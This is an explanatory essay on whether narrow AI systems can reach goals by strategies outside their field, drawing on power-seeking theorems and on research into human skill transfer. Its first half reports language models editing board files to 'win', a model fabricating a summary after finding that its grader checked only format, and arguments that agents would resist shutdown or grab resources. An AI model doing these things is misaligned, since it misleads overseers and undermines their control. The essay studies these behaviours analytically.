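# Can Narrowly Trained AI Systems Find Strategies Outside Their Field?

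## What would it mean for a narrow system to find a strategy outside its field?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence designed for one task or a few closely similar ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples, and contrasts such systems with general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. A narrow system normally reaches its goal by means that belong to its task. A chess program, for example, wins by playing good chess. AI safety researchers ask whether a narrow system could also reach its goal by other means, such as influencing the people who run it or acquiring more computing power. If it could, that would weaken the argument in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) that narrow systems may pose fewer safety risks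 than general ones. The question also matters for proposals built on narrow systems, above all comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) in which general capability comes from many task-focused services.

### One goal, two systems

Suppose two systems have the same goal, winning at chess. One is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) built at the AI company DeepMind and described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its neural network takes in a description of the board and returns a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of how the game will end. A move combines one of 64 starting squares with one of 73 ways of leaving it: 56 queen-like moves (one to seven squares in eight directions), eight knight jumps, and nine ways of promoting a pawn to a piece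 other than a queen. That makes 4,672 possible outputs. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest, so it can only play legal chess moves, whatever happens inside the network.

The other system is a general language model, which has learned from a very large body of text, with access to the computer that runs the game. It can send a move, but it can also open files, run commands and change the record of where the pieces stand. If the goal is only for the computer to register a win, editing that record works as well as checkmate. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), a set of tests built around tic-tac-toe, the language models' most common exploit was to rewrite the board so that their own side already had a winning line. Some went further and changed the rules, for example so that a full board counted as a win for their side. Bondarenko and colleagues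 demonstrated similar conduct in chess in 2025. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) fairly describes both as toy settings. The tests show that such a strategy is open to a general model, but they provide much less evidence about how often one would turn up in ordinary work.

### Four things "narrow" can mean

Both chess players have a narrow goal. AlphaZero scores +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the language model is told to win the game, which is much the same goal. The difference between them must therefore come from something other than their goals.

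A system is narrow partly because of its training data. AlphaZero started from random play and learned from 44 million games against itself in about nine hours. A general model learns from text and other material from across the internet.

A system can be narrow partly in its knowledge, meaning the information it holds or can obtain when it acts. AlphaZero began with the rules of chess, and its network receives the recent positions of the pieces, repetitions, the side to move, castling rights and two move counts. None of these inputs describes the opponent or the machine AlphaZero runs on. Silver and colleagues also trained a separate copy for each game, so the chess network has learned nothing about Go. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on text describing file systems, tournament rules and ways of persuading people.

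A system whose final training data is narrow can still have broad knowledge. Michaud and colleagues point out that developers who want a specialist today typically take a general model and train it further on one task. A coding assistant made this way keeps a great deal of information that no programmer will ever need from it.

Convenience explains much of this practice, but there may be a deeper reason. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which one skill combined four simpler ones. When the training data included examples of the simpler skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined skill within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 when the data contained only the combined skill. They stress that the task is contrived, and many real specialist systems don't need such broad training. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need a library of text. Still, the result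 suggests that some narrow skills are hard to learn from narrow data alone.

Finally, a system can be narrow in its actions. A language model trained further on chess games and allowed to return only moves has narrow actions but broad knowledge. A system with few possible actions can still have large effects. For example, an algorithm that only picks the next post in a social media feed affects a person with every pick.

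### Terms for training and transfer

An optimizer is a process or system that searches for whatever scores best on a given measure. AlphaZero involves two of them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of a game and $v$ is the network's estimate of it, so the first term penalizes bad forecasts. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities $p$ towards $\pi$, the probabilities produced by a search through possible continuations. The last term keeps the parameters small. The search is itself an optimizer. For each move in training, it runs 800 simulated continuations and favours moves that turn out well. The training algorithm shapes the system from outside, whereas the search is part of how the finished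 system chooses a move.

A training domain is the range of situations, actions and feedback that a system met in training. For AlphaZero, it consists of the positions that arose in self-play, the legal moves and the game results. An instrumental strategy is something done because it helps to reach a goal rather than for its own sake. AlphaZero gets no points for capturing a rook, but capturing rooks helps it win games. A cross-domain strategy is an instrumental strategy that works through actions or effects outside the training domain. For a model trained only to play moves, editing the board file would be an example. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals favour the same means, is a separate question.

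Bengio and colleagues describe several stages in training a general model. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio over weeks or months and acquires a broad base of information. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, such as a large collection of radiological images for a model meant to help with scans. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a higher score. AlphaZero learned this way from the results of its games, and developers train language models the same way on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

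Psychologists distinguish near transfer from far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as carrying a skill between closely related fields, such as from algebra to geometry, and far transfer as carrying it between loosely related ones, such as from algebra to Chinese. Chess lessons that improved a child's mathematics would also be far transfer. The boundary is a matter of judgement, because a task may be close to the trained one in some respects and remote in others. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) lists nine dimensions along which transfer can vary. Gobet and Sala accept that some cases are ambiguous but think most are easy to classify.

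### Three routes to a cross-domain strategy

A system might find the strategy by trial and error during training. It does something more or less at random, the score goes up, and training makes that behaviour more likely. The system doesn't need to understand why the behaviour works. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, discuss a hypothetical recommender that is scored on clicks. An agitated user's clicks may be easier to predict. If so, posts that agitate people will tend to score higher, and training will make the system show them more often, even if nothing inside it represents a user's mood. Once a strategy has been rewarded in training, it is part of the training domain. So a strategy found this way counts as cross-domain relative to what the system had met before its first success, and usually also relative to what the designers had in mind.

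On the transfer route, the system carries over something useful it learned in another setting. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested for this using specification gaming, which means scoring well through actions developers or users did not intend. They compared four pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with training data that included maths and code. In every pair, the later model gamed its instructions more often. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 43 per cent in relative terms even in settings that involved no programming, such as one where a model could meet a sales quota only by logging an invalid sale. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* similarly describes learned exploits as behaving like general skills and helping models find more exploits.

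The comparison doesn't isolate transfer. Some of the models had also received reinforcement learning on a broader set of tasks, and some of the earlier versions made too little progress in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat. Part of the increase may therefore come from greater competence rather than a habit carried over.

In the reasoning route, the system works out the strategy from what it knows of the world, without needing earlier success with anything similar. A chess professional who has never bribed an arbiter can see in the same way that a bribe might help. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize a set of articles, one of which was missing. It read the file containing the scoring code, found that the code checked only the format of an answer, and made up a summary in that format. This looks like reasoning from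 the facts at hand, but habit may have played a part, since Anthropic has attributed some of the same model's shortcuts in programming to similar shortcuts that earned rewards in training. A single episode can involve more than one route, and they can't always be told apart from the transcript alone.

Evidence on transfer, whether in people or in neural networks, bears directly only on the transfer route. Even if studies showed that far transfer never happens, a training process could still find a useful trick by accident, since that requires no earlier skill. A system with broad knowledge could also still infer that changing a file would change a result. The chess player who offers a bribe gets the idea from knowing how people behave, not from playing chess. Evidence on transfer does bear indirectly on the reasoning route, because a general ability to reason may itself transfer from training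 on maths and code to other work.

### Four conditions

Whatever the route, a cross-domain strategy has to meet four conditions. The system's outputs must be able to carry out the strategy, and the strategy must improve the score. The information the strategy depends on must be available, and the search or reasoning must be able to find the strategy.

Everitt and colleagues give the conditions on outputs and score a mathematical form. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, containing a decision $D$, a score or utility $U$, and other variables such as $X$. The system has what they call an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, under every optimal policy,

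$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

for some alternative decision $d$, where $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is the information available at the time of the decision. To read the left-hand side, let $X$ change as it would have changed under $d$, but keep the decision's other effects as they were. If the expected score moves, then control of $X$ is a tool for raising it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from $D$ through $X$ to $U$.

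In the recommender case, the opinions a user held beforehand affect clicks, but no choice of post can change them. Posts can influence the user's later opinions, which also affect clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the system on the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences would predict. Posts may still sway people, but swaying them no longer raises the system's score. The method is limited because a diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, and the designer has to know the causal links to draw it.

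Real systems fall short of an optimal policy, so whether they find a strategy also depends on their information and search. If AlphaZero played a tired human who blunders in complicated positions, its moves could produce such positions, and doing so would win more games, so the conditions on outputs and score would both hold. But none of its inputs describes the opponent, and its search simulates an opponent who plays as it does. It also trained only against itself, so it was never rewarded for exploiting a tired human's mistakes. It might play a complicated line because the line is good chess, but not because this opponent is tired.

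However, a system's official inputs can carry information about things that are not on the list. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender, but not their race. If race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects grades, race will still affect the best predictions. Removing the school from the inputs breaks that link.

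AlphaZero tries unlikely moves during its search because its designers add random noise to its choices, but the noise only leads to other legal moves. More computing power would let it search more chess positions. A language model, by contrast, can consider anything it can put into words, including the file that stores the board.

Where the information and the search must come from depends on how the system reaches the strategy. In trial and error, the training process can supply both, because random variation produces strategies to try and the score shows which ones worked. A system that reasons its way to a strategy must have the relevant facts when it acts and be able to combine them. Meeting all four conditions makes a cross-domain strategy possible but not certain. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told models not to exploit particular features of a task, the models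 exploited them much less often but did not stop altogether.

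## When would such a strategy serve a narrow goal?

A cross-domain strategy has to raise a system's score, however the system finds it. Most of the argument about when it would do so comes from a literature on systems far more capable than AlphaZero, though chess is a common example there. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro started that literature in 2008 with a paper on what he called the basic AI drives. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, describes a chess-playing robot powerful enough to foresee the effects of its actions. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it will rate being turned off as a very bad outcome and act to prevent it. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. *Rational agents have universal drives*,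 a 2013 text on Omohundro's website, adds money to the list, since the robot could spend it on chess books and tutors.

The argument depends on Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal. AlphaZero doesn't fit that definition because it can only make legal moves.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had made a more extreme version of this point. Drexler recounts a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky observed that converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess.

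In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized such examples into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that certain means, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents won't necessarily pursue a means just because it would help with many goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together.

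This objection works well against predictions about agents with many goals, but it is less reassuring about narrow systems. AlphaZero's score, for example, gives no weight to fairness, so fairness can't offset the benefit of a bribe. For such a system, a strategy is worthwhile if it adds more to the score than it takes away. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses human behaviour to illustrate why the effort required matters. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the return on the effort is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

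### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions made in steps. Each process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the chosen action. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is patient. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from state $s$.

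Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, which stand for the goals an agent might have. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

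In a small example, an agent can move from its starting point either to a state called Off, which it can never leave, or to a state called A. From A it can stay put or move to B, and from B it can stay or go back. The reward of each state is drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent in Off collects the same reward forever, so the formula reduces to that reward, which averages 1/2, and Off has a POWER of 1/2. An agent in A can settle in whichever of A and B has the higher reward. The larger of two random draws averages 2/3, so A has a POWER of 2/3. With $n$ linked states to choose from, the POWER would be $n/(n+1)$, so each extra option adds less than the one before. The second adds about 0.17, and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

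The theorem doesn't depend on drawing rewards evenly like this, but it needs a kind of symmetry. Each policy produces a record of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. State $s$ contains a copy of state $s'$ if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every record available from $s'$ into one available from $s$. (Turner and colleagues don't require this for records that are never the single best choice for any reward function.) In the example, swapping Off with A is enough, because staying in Off forever becomes staying in A forever. A also allows a move to B.

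When the condition holds, $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most distributions of rewards. "Most" here means that if any distribution's rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the reassignments favour $s$ as favour $s'$. This is true because the swap turns each reassignment favouring $s'$ into one favouring $s$, and no two become the same one.

Under a similar condition, Turner and colleagues prove that the action that keeps more options open also tends to be optimal. Suppose Off, A and B have the rewards 3, 2 and 1 in each of the six possible orders. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going to A is best in four of the six cases, and Off is best only when its reward is 3. With $\gamma = 0.1$, each action is best in three cases, so the advantage of keeping options open depends on how much future rewards count. The best action changes when the rewards are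 2 for Off, 1 for A and 3 for B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent can collect 20 in Off, or 28 by passing through A to B. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it gets about 2.2 in Off but only 1.3 by the other path, because B's reward arrives a step too late.

For fully patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward, the theorem needs less symmetry and covers more familiar environments. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends up in a state that never changes, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, including many unlike the real score. Turner and colleagues conclude that fully patient agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could, and conjecture that very patient ones would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

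### The edge of the modelled world

All of this applies only to the states on the list. For a chess program, the states are positions and the actions are legal moves. The rule that determines the next state includes the opponent's replies. None of the states represents someone having pulled out the power cord, and none of the actions rents a second computer. If such a program gains POWER, it does so on the board, for example by keeping its pieces mobile.

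A similar limit applied when OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes how both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, because these affected who could see whom. This small-scale example is evidence that a system with a simple goal can learn to acquire useful resources, although the blocks were part of the game.

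Even on the board, the actual reward matters more than the general tendency. Most ways of assigning rewards to chess positions would give an agent some reason to keep playing, but a program rewarded for winning tries to reach checkmate, which ends the game. Thorstad raises the general difficulty that an agent maximizes its own rewards rather than reshuffled versions of them, so counting the reshuffled versions tells us little about what a given agent will do. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards and don't pick them at random.

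*The fantasies around basic AI drives*, a 2018 blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers defined, so more computing power cannot, by definition, take the program outside that space. This is right about AlphaZero, but because of how AlphaZero works, not because of what winning at chess means. For a language model that can edit the file recording the game, the relevant states include the file's contents. A modeller could then add states in which someone has shut the model down, and the theorem might apply to those states.

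Designers also decide which states earn the score. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, adding to the number directly works better than playing chess, but if its goal is to win actual games, changing the register achieves nothing.

Modelling the wider world adds another difficulty, because the answer can depend on how the modeller divides that world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of linked states called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does no harm. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem favours going there. In the small example, splitting Off into three linked states raises its POWER from 1/2 to 3/4, above the 2/3 of A. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see the new states as much the same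 and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to that reply but points out that it abandons the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

The original theorem also assumes that policies are optimal and that a trained agent's goals match its reward function. According to a footnote in another version of the paper, copied by the Longterm Wiki, the second assumption is roughly true for chess when the only reward is for winning, but untrue in some other cases. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* relaxes the first assumption by considering a range of decision-makers, including optimal ones, random ones and ones that learn from experience.

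Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the Markov framework and allows an agent to have any preferences over final outcomes. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. He argues that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Few specialized systems are in that position. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, studies agents with randomly selected desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that such agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could reduce those options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

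### Goals that come to an end

With a narrow system, there is usually no need to guess at random goals, because the designers chose the score. Drexler's reply to the convergence thesis starts from what such scores are like. The thesis covers a wide range of goals, he argues, but only goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it, and greater intelligence would not enlarge that goal. For a task of limited scope and duration, pursuing longer-term subgoals brings no net benefit and wastes resources. (Drexler makes the separate claim that training can remove such off-task behaviour.)

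Drexler supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a very intelligent system need not have benign goals, but Drexler uses it to argue that such a system can equally have small ones.

A goal can be narrow in subject but unbounded, with no end date and no amount that counts as enough. Drexler, for example, describes a system that can read from and write to the internet and is trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the net flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make the bet pay.

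Chess goals also differ in whether they have an end point. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduces his argument to a system whose goal is to play good chess, which it can't do if someone turns it off. That goal has no end point, but a system that aims only to win this afternoon's game gains nothing by staying on tonight. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same observation about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Survival helps the robot only until it has fetched the coffee. A bounded goal therefore shortens the period in which resisting shutdown would help, but doesn't eliminate it, because switching the robot off on its way to the kitchen would still stop it from fetching the coffee.

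*Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that a system aiming only at short-term reward can still do work that pays off much later, provided that its supervisors can recognize good work when they see it. Such a system has no long-term goal that would give it a reason to seek power over the long term. The paper also acknowledges that developers may not have enough control over what their systems end up aiming for, and that training directly for long-term results may prove more competitive.

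### How much certainty is worth paying for

Defenders of the convergence thesis reply to Drexler that even when a goal has an end point, a system can keep improving its chance of success until then. Suppose a system has a 99 per cent chance of winning one game, and a second computer would raise that to 99.5 per cent. If the system maximizes its chance of winning and taking the computer has no downside, it does better to take it. The same applies to a third and a fourth. After the game, the system might still be slightly unsure whether the result had been recorded correctly, and could check again. If nothing else counts in its score, even a tiny gain in certainty justifies using any amount of resources, so the system again has a reason to pursue Minsky's subgoal.

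A cost changes the calculation. Let $p_n$ be the chance of success with $n$ extra units of resources, let success be worth 1 point, and let each unit cost $c$ points. Another unit pays only if

$$p_{n+1}-p_n > c$$

Suppose the chance of failure starts at 1 per cent and each extra unit halves it. The first four units then add 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and 0.000625 to the chance of success. The system should stop after three units if each one takes 0.001 points off its score, and should never stop if they take nothing off.

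A strategy also can't raise the chance of success by more than the remaining chance of failure. A system that already succeeds 99 per cent of the time can gain at most 1 percentage point, so a trick with a 2 per cent risk of disqualification isn't worth trying. A system with a 5 per cent chance against a much stronger opponent could gain up to 95 percentage points, so the same trick might be well worth the risk. Other things being equal, cross-domain strategies are most useful on tasks that a system can't do well by ordinary means.

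Much then depends on whose expenses and losses the score includes. A system scored only on results is not restrained by its owner's electricity bill or by harm to a stranger whose computer it borrows. Drexler writes that longer-term subgoals would waste resources, but his conclusion follows only if the waste counts against the system. He assumes that practical tasks must be finished without undue cost or delay, and developers who pay for computing power have a reason to penalize its use. They have less reason to penalize other people's expenses and losses, and they may not think of all of them.

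Time limits help in a similar way, but only partly. If a game will be over in three hours, a chip factory that takes years to build is useless, and so is most of Minsky's machinery. But borrowing idle processors on the same network may take only seconds. A deadline rules out strategies that are slower than the task, but quicker ones have to be ruled out by their other disadvantages.

The deadline must apply to what earns the score as well as to the work. If a win is scored when the final move is played, nothing that happens afterwards can change the score, but if it counts only when the official record still shows a win a year later, the system has a reason to guard the record for that year. Adding up results over an endless series of games brings back the open-ended goal in Omohundro's argument, even though each game is short.

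Capping the reward isn't enough on its own, because a system that gets one point for a win and nothing for a second can still raise its expected score by making the first more certain. An instruction to stop once success is 99 per cent likely would remove the incentive to go further, but the system would need a reliable estimate of its own chances, and it could still have a reason to use outside resources to get from 60 per cent to 99. Drexler's conclusion holds best for tasks where only results before a deadline count and using any available resource lowers the score. The counter-reply is strongest where a system can get useful resources quickly without lowering its score.

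## How far do people carry skills from one field to another?

Even if a strategy outside a system's field would raise its score, the system still has to find it. One way to do so is to carry over something learned in another field. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how well people do this.

Many nineteenth-century teachers believed that subjects such as Latin trained the mind as a whole, much as exercise strengthens the body. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practising one task improves performance on others. In one experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both an e and an s, and took tests on marking other words before and after. In another, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the right answer after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses, they had improved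 a great deal on rectangles, but all except one improved less on other shapes.

Even among rectangles, practice helped more with some sizes than others. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres when the true area was 41, and half that when it was 42. The person made only ten guesses at each size, so a single gap like this could be luck. But in four of the six sets of guesses they checked, Thorndike and Woodworth found too many large gaps for chance to be a plausible explanation.

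They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two have elements in common. An element can be an idea or a habit as well as a movement. The one exception in the rectangle experiment was a person who had noticed their own tendency to guess too low and learned to allow for it, which worked just as well for triangles. Practice at one task can also make someone worse at another, which psychologists call negative transfer. For example, a driver used to keeping right may make mistakes in a country where people drive on the left.

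The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who learned to repeat back strings of more than 70 digits. He turned groups of digits into running times, so that 3591 became 3 minutes 59.1 seconds for a mile. When researchers gave him letters, he could remember only about seven, because his method worked only on numbers.

The theory doesn't explain how to count common elements. Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, instead compares tasks on nine dimensions. Three describe what a person carries over: the kind of skill, the change in performance researchers measure, and how much the person has to remember without help. The other six describe the change of setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social situation and the form of the task, such as written or spoken. When a child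 uses an idea from chess in a maths test an hour later in the same classroom, little changes except the field, but nearly everything about the setting changes if an adult uses that idea 20 years later to negotiate the price of a house. Barnett and Ceci therefore thought it a mistake to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, and many important conditions that nobody had tested.

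### What a few weeks of training add

*Does Far Transfer Exist* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, which is about 7 or 8 points on an IQ test. Chess might make people cleverer, or clever people might be more likely to take it up and do well at it. To find out which, researchers give chess lessons to some children and compare their progress with that of other children.

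They usually express the result as an effect size, such as

$$g=\frac{(M_{e,\mathrm{post}}-M_{e,\mathrm{pre}})-(M_{c,\mathrm{post}}-M_{c,\mathrm{pre}})}{SD_{\mathrm{pre}}}\left(1-\frac{3}{4N-9}\right)$$

Here $M_e$ and $M_c$ are the average scores of the trained group and the comparison group, measured before and after the training. $SD_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the standard deviation before the training, and the last factor corrects slightly for the number of participants $N$. Suppose the trained children go from 100 to 106 on an IQ test and the others from 100 to 102. The trained children gained 4 points more, and dividing by the standard deviation of 15 gives an effect of about 0.27.

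The result depends heavily on what the other children were doing. Children who join a new programme may enjoy the novelty, expect to improve and try harder on the second test. A passive control group carries on as usual and gets none of these benefits, while an active control group spends the time on another engaging activity and should get most of them. If an active group in the example had gone from 100 to 105, the effect would have been about 0.07, and most of the apparent benefit of the lessons would have come from taking part in something new.

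Sala and Gobet combined the results of many experiments on children and young adolescents, and found that training improved other skills less when the control group did a different activity (an active group) than when it did not (a passive group). Music lessons improved other cognitive and academic skills by 0.25 standard deviations compared with passive groups, but by only 0.03 compared with active ones. For working-memory training, which exercises the ability to hold information in mind and use it, the far-transfer effects were 0.18 compared with passive groups and 0.05 compared with active ones. Compared with active groups, neither music lessons nor working-memory training had an effect clearly different from zero. For chess, the average effect was 0.34, but only one study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10.

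Near transfer was much stronger. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.46 standard deviations compared with passive control groups and 0.44 compared with active ones, so enthusiasm can't explain much of the improvement. An improvement of 0.44 would move an average child above about 67 per cent of other children, while an improvement of 0.05 would move the child above only 52 per cent.

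### Combining the combined results

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis. It averages the results of many meta-analyses, each of which averages the results of many experiments, and tests whether the meta-analyses' results differ by more than chance would produce. It used 1,555 effect sizes from nearly 22,000 participants.

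The first of three models covered near transfer from working-memory training in 99 samples of people, including typical children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults. The second covered far transfer from the same training in 119 samples. The third added video games, music, chess and exergames (games that combine mental and physical exercise), for a total of 233 samples.

Sala and colleagues also corrected for publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so published small studies tend to overestimate effects. One correction plots each study's effect against its margin of error and extends the trend line to a margin of zero to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

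With that correction, and counting only studies with active control groups, the average near-transfer effect was 0.19. Typical children benefited about twice as much as adults. The average far-transfer effect was 0.01 in the second model and 0.00 in the third. Sala and colleagues concluded that lack of far transfer is a constant feature of human cognition, regardless of training programme or age group.

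They suspect that even the near transfer didn't come from a real increase in working memory. People with better working memory tend to do better at reasoning and schoolwork, so if the training had increased it, reasoning and schoolwork should have improved too. A simpler explanation is that people learned ways of handling a particular type of memory task, as the student did with his running times.

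The claim that all the programmes have the same effect is less well supported than the finding that their average effect is zero. Sala and colleagues assumed that the true effect of training couldn't be negative, and where they found no good evidence of a positive effect, they generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero. This rule makes the estimates more alike. In the third model, chance alone should have given the ten corrected averages a variance of about 0.003, but the actual variance was about 0.0001, less than chance would normally allow. The rule didn't affect the uncorrected averages. With active control groups, these had a mean of 0.04 and varied by about as much as chance would predict.

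Some of these averages also rest on few studies; only three chess studies, for example, had active control groups. Half the training and control groups in the collection had about 20 people or fewer, but an experiment needs about 175 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. The evidence is stronger against large general benefits than against small benefits from particular programmes.

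In their later review, Gobet and Sala argue that researchers see differences between programmes because they underestimate the role of chance. They retell an example from a textbook on meta-analysis, in which a computer simulated 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. It drew them all from a population with a single true correlation of 0.33, yet the studies' correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. The link also seemed stronger in large organizations, although the type of organization was assigned at random.

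The warning is fair, but it doesn't fully address Barnett and Ceci's argument. Sala and colleagues used only tests taken immediately after training, and most of the programmes they compared lasted weeks or months. Those programmes cover a small part of the nine dimensions. Even if they all have much the same effect on general ability, other kinds of learning could carry over better.

### The dispute over music

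An active control group can also skew the comparison if its training is too close to the test. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed a 2020 meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet covering 54 studies of music lessons. That meta-analysis had found an overall effect of 0.18, which fell to 0.06 in the studies with active control groups. Bigand and Tillmann noticed that some of those groups had practised almost the same thing as the test. In several studies, for example, the control children had training in the sounds of language, and the researchers then tested everyone on that skill. The music group needed far transfer to do well, while the control group needed only near transfer.

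Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 effect sizes of this kind, and the overall effect rose slightly to 0.21. It was 0.23 after they also removed studies without a test before the lessons and seven results that had an unusually strong influence on the average. Other recent meta-analyses of music lessons had reported 0.26 and 0.28. Bigand and Tillmann argue that an effect of this size is useful for a cheap activity that children enjoy.

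The objection to the control groups is good, but the figure of 0.23 combines studies with active and passive control groups, so it may still include some benefit from novelty and expectation. The difference between the two kinds of study was not statistically significant, but with so few studies, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

Bigand and Tillmann also analyzed the 21 results they had removed. The music groups did slightly worse than the specially trained control groups, by 0.13 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that far transfer from music may therefore rival near transfer from language training. But these results came from only eight studies, and the uncertainty ranges from a disadvantage of 0.35 for music to an advantage of 0.10. Music may have a small general benefit, but neither side's figures support a large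 one.

### Longer and broader training

School lasts much longer than any of these programmes, and its effects are easier to detect. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. People who do well on intelligence tests also tend to stay in education longer, so a simple comparison would mix up cause and effect. To avoid this, the paper used three kinds of study.

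One kind of study compares children born just before and just after the birthday cut-off for starting school, who are almost the same age but differ by a whole year of schooling. A second kind uses laws that forced pupils to stay at school longer, and a third follows individuals and allows for their scores in childhood. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) summarize the results in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*. An extra year of schooling added 5.23 IQ points in the first kind of study, 2.06 in the second and 1.20 in the third.

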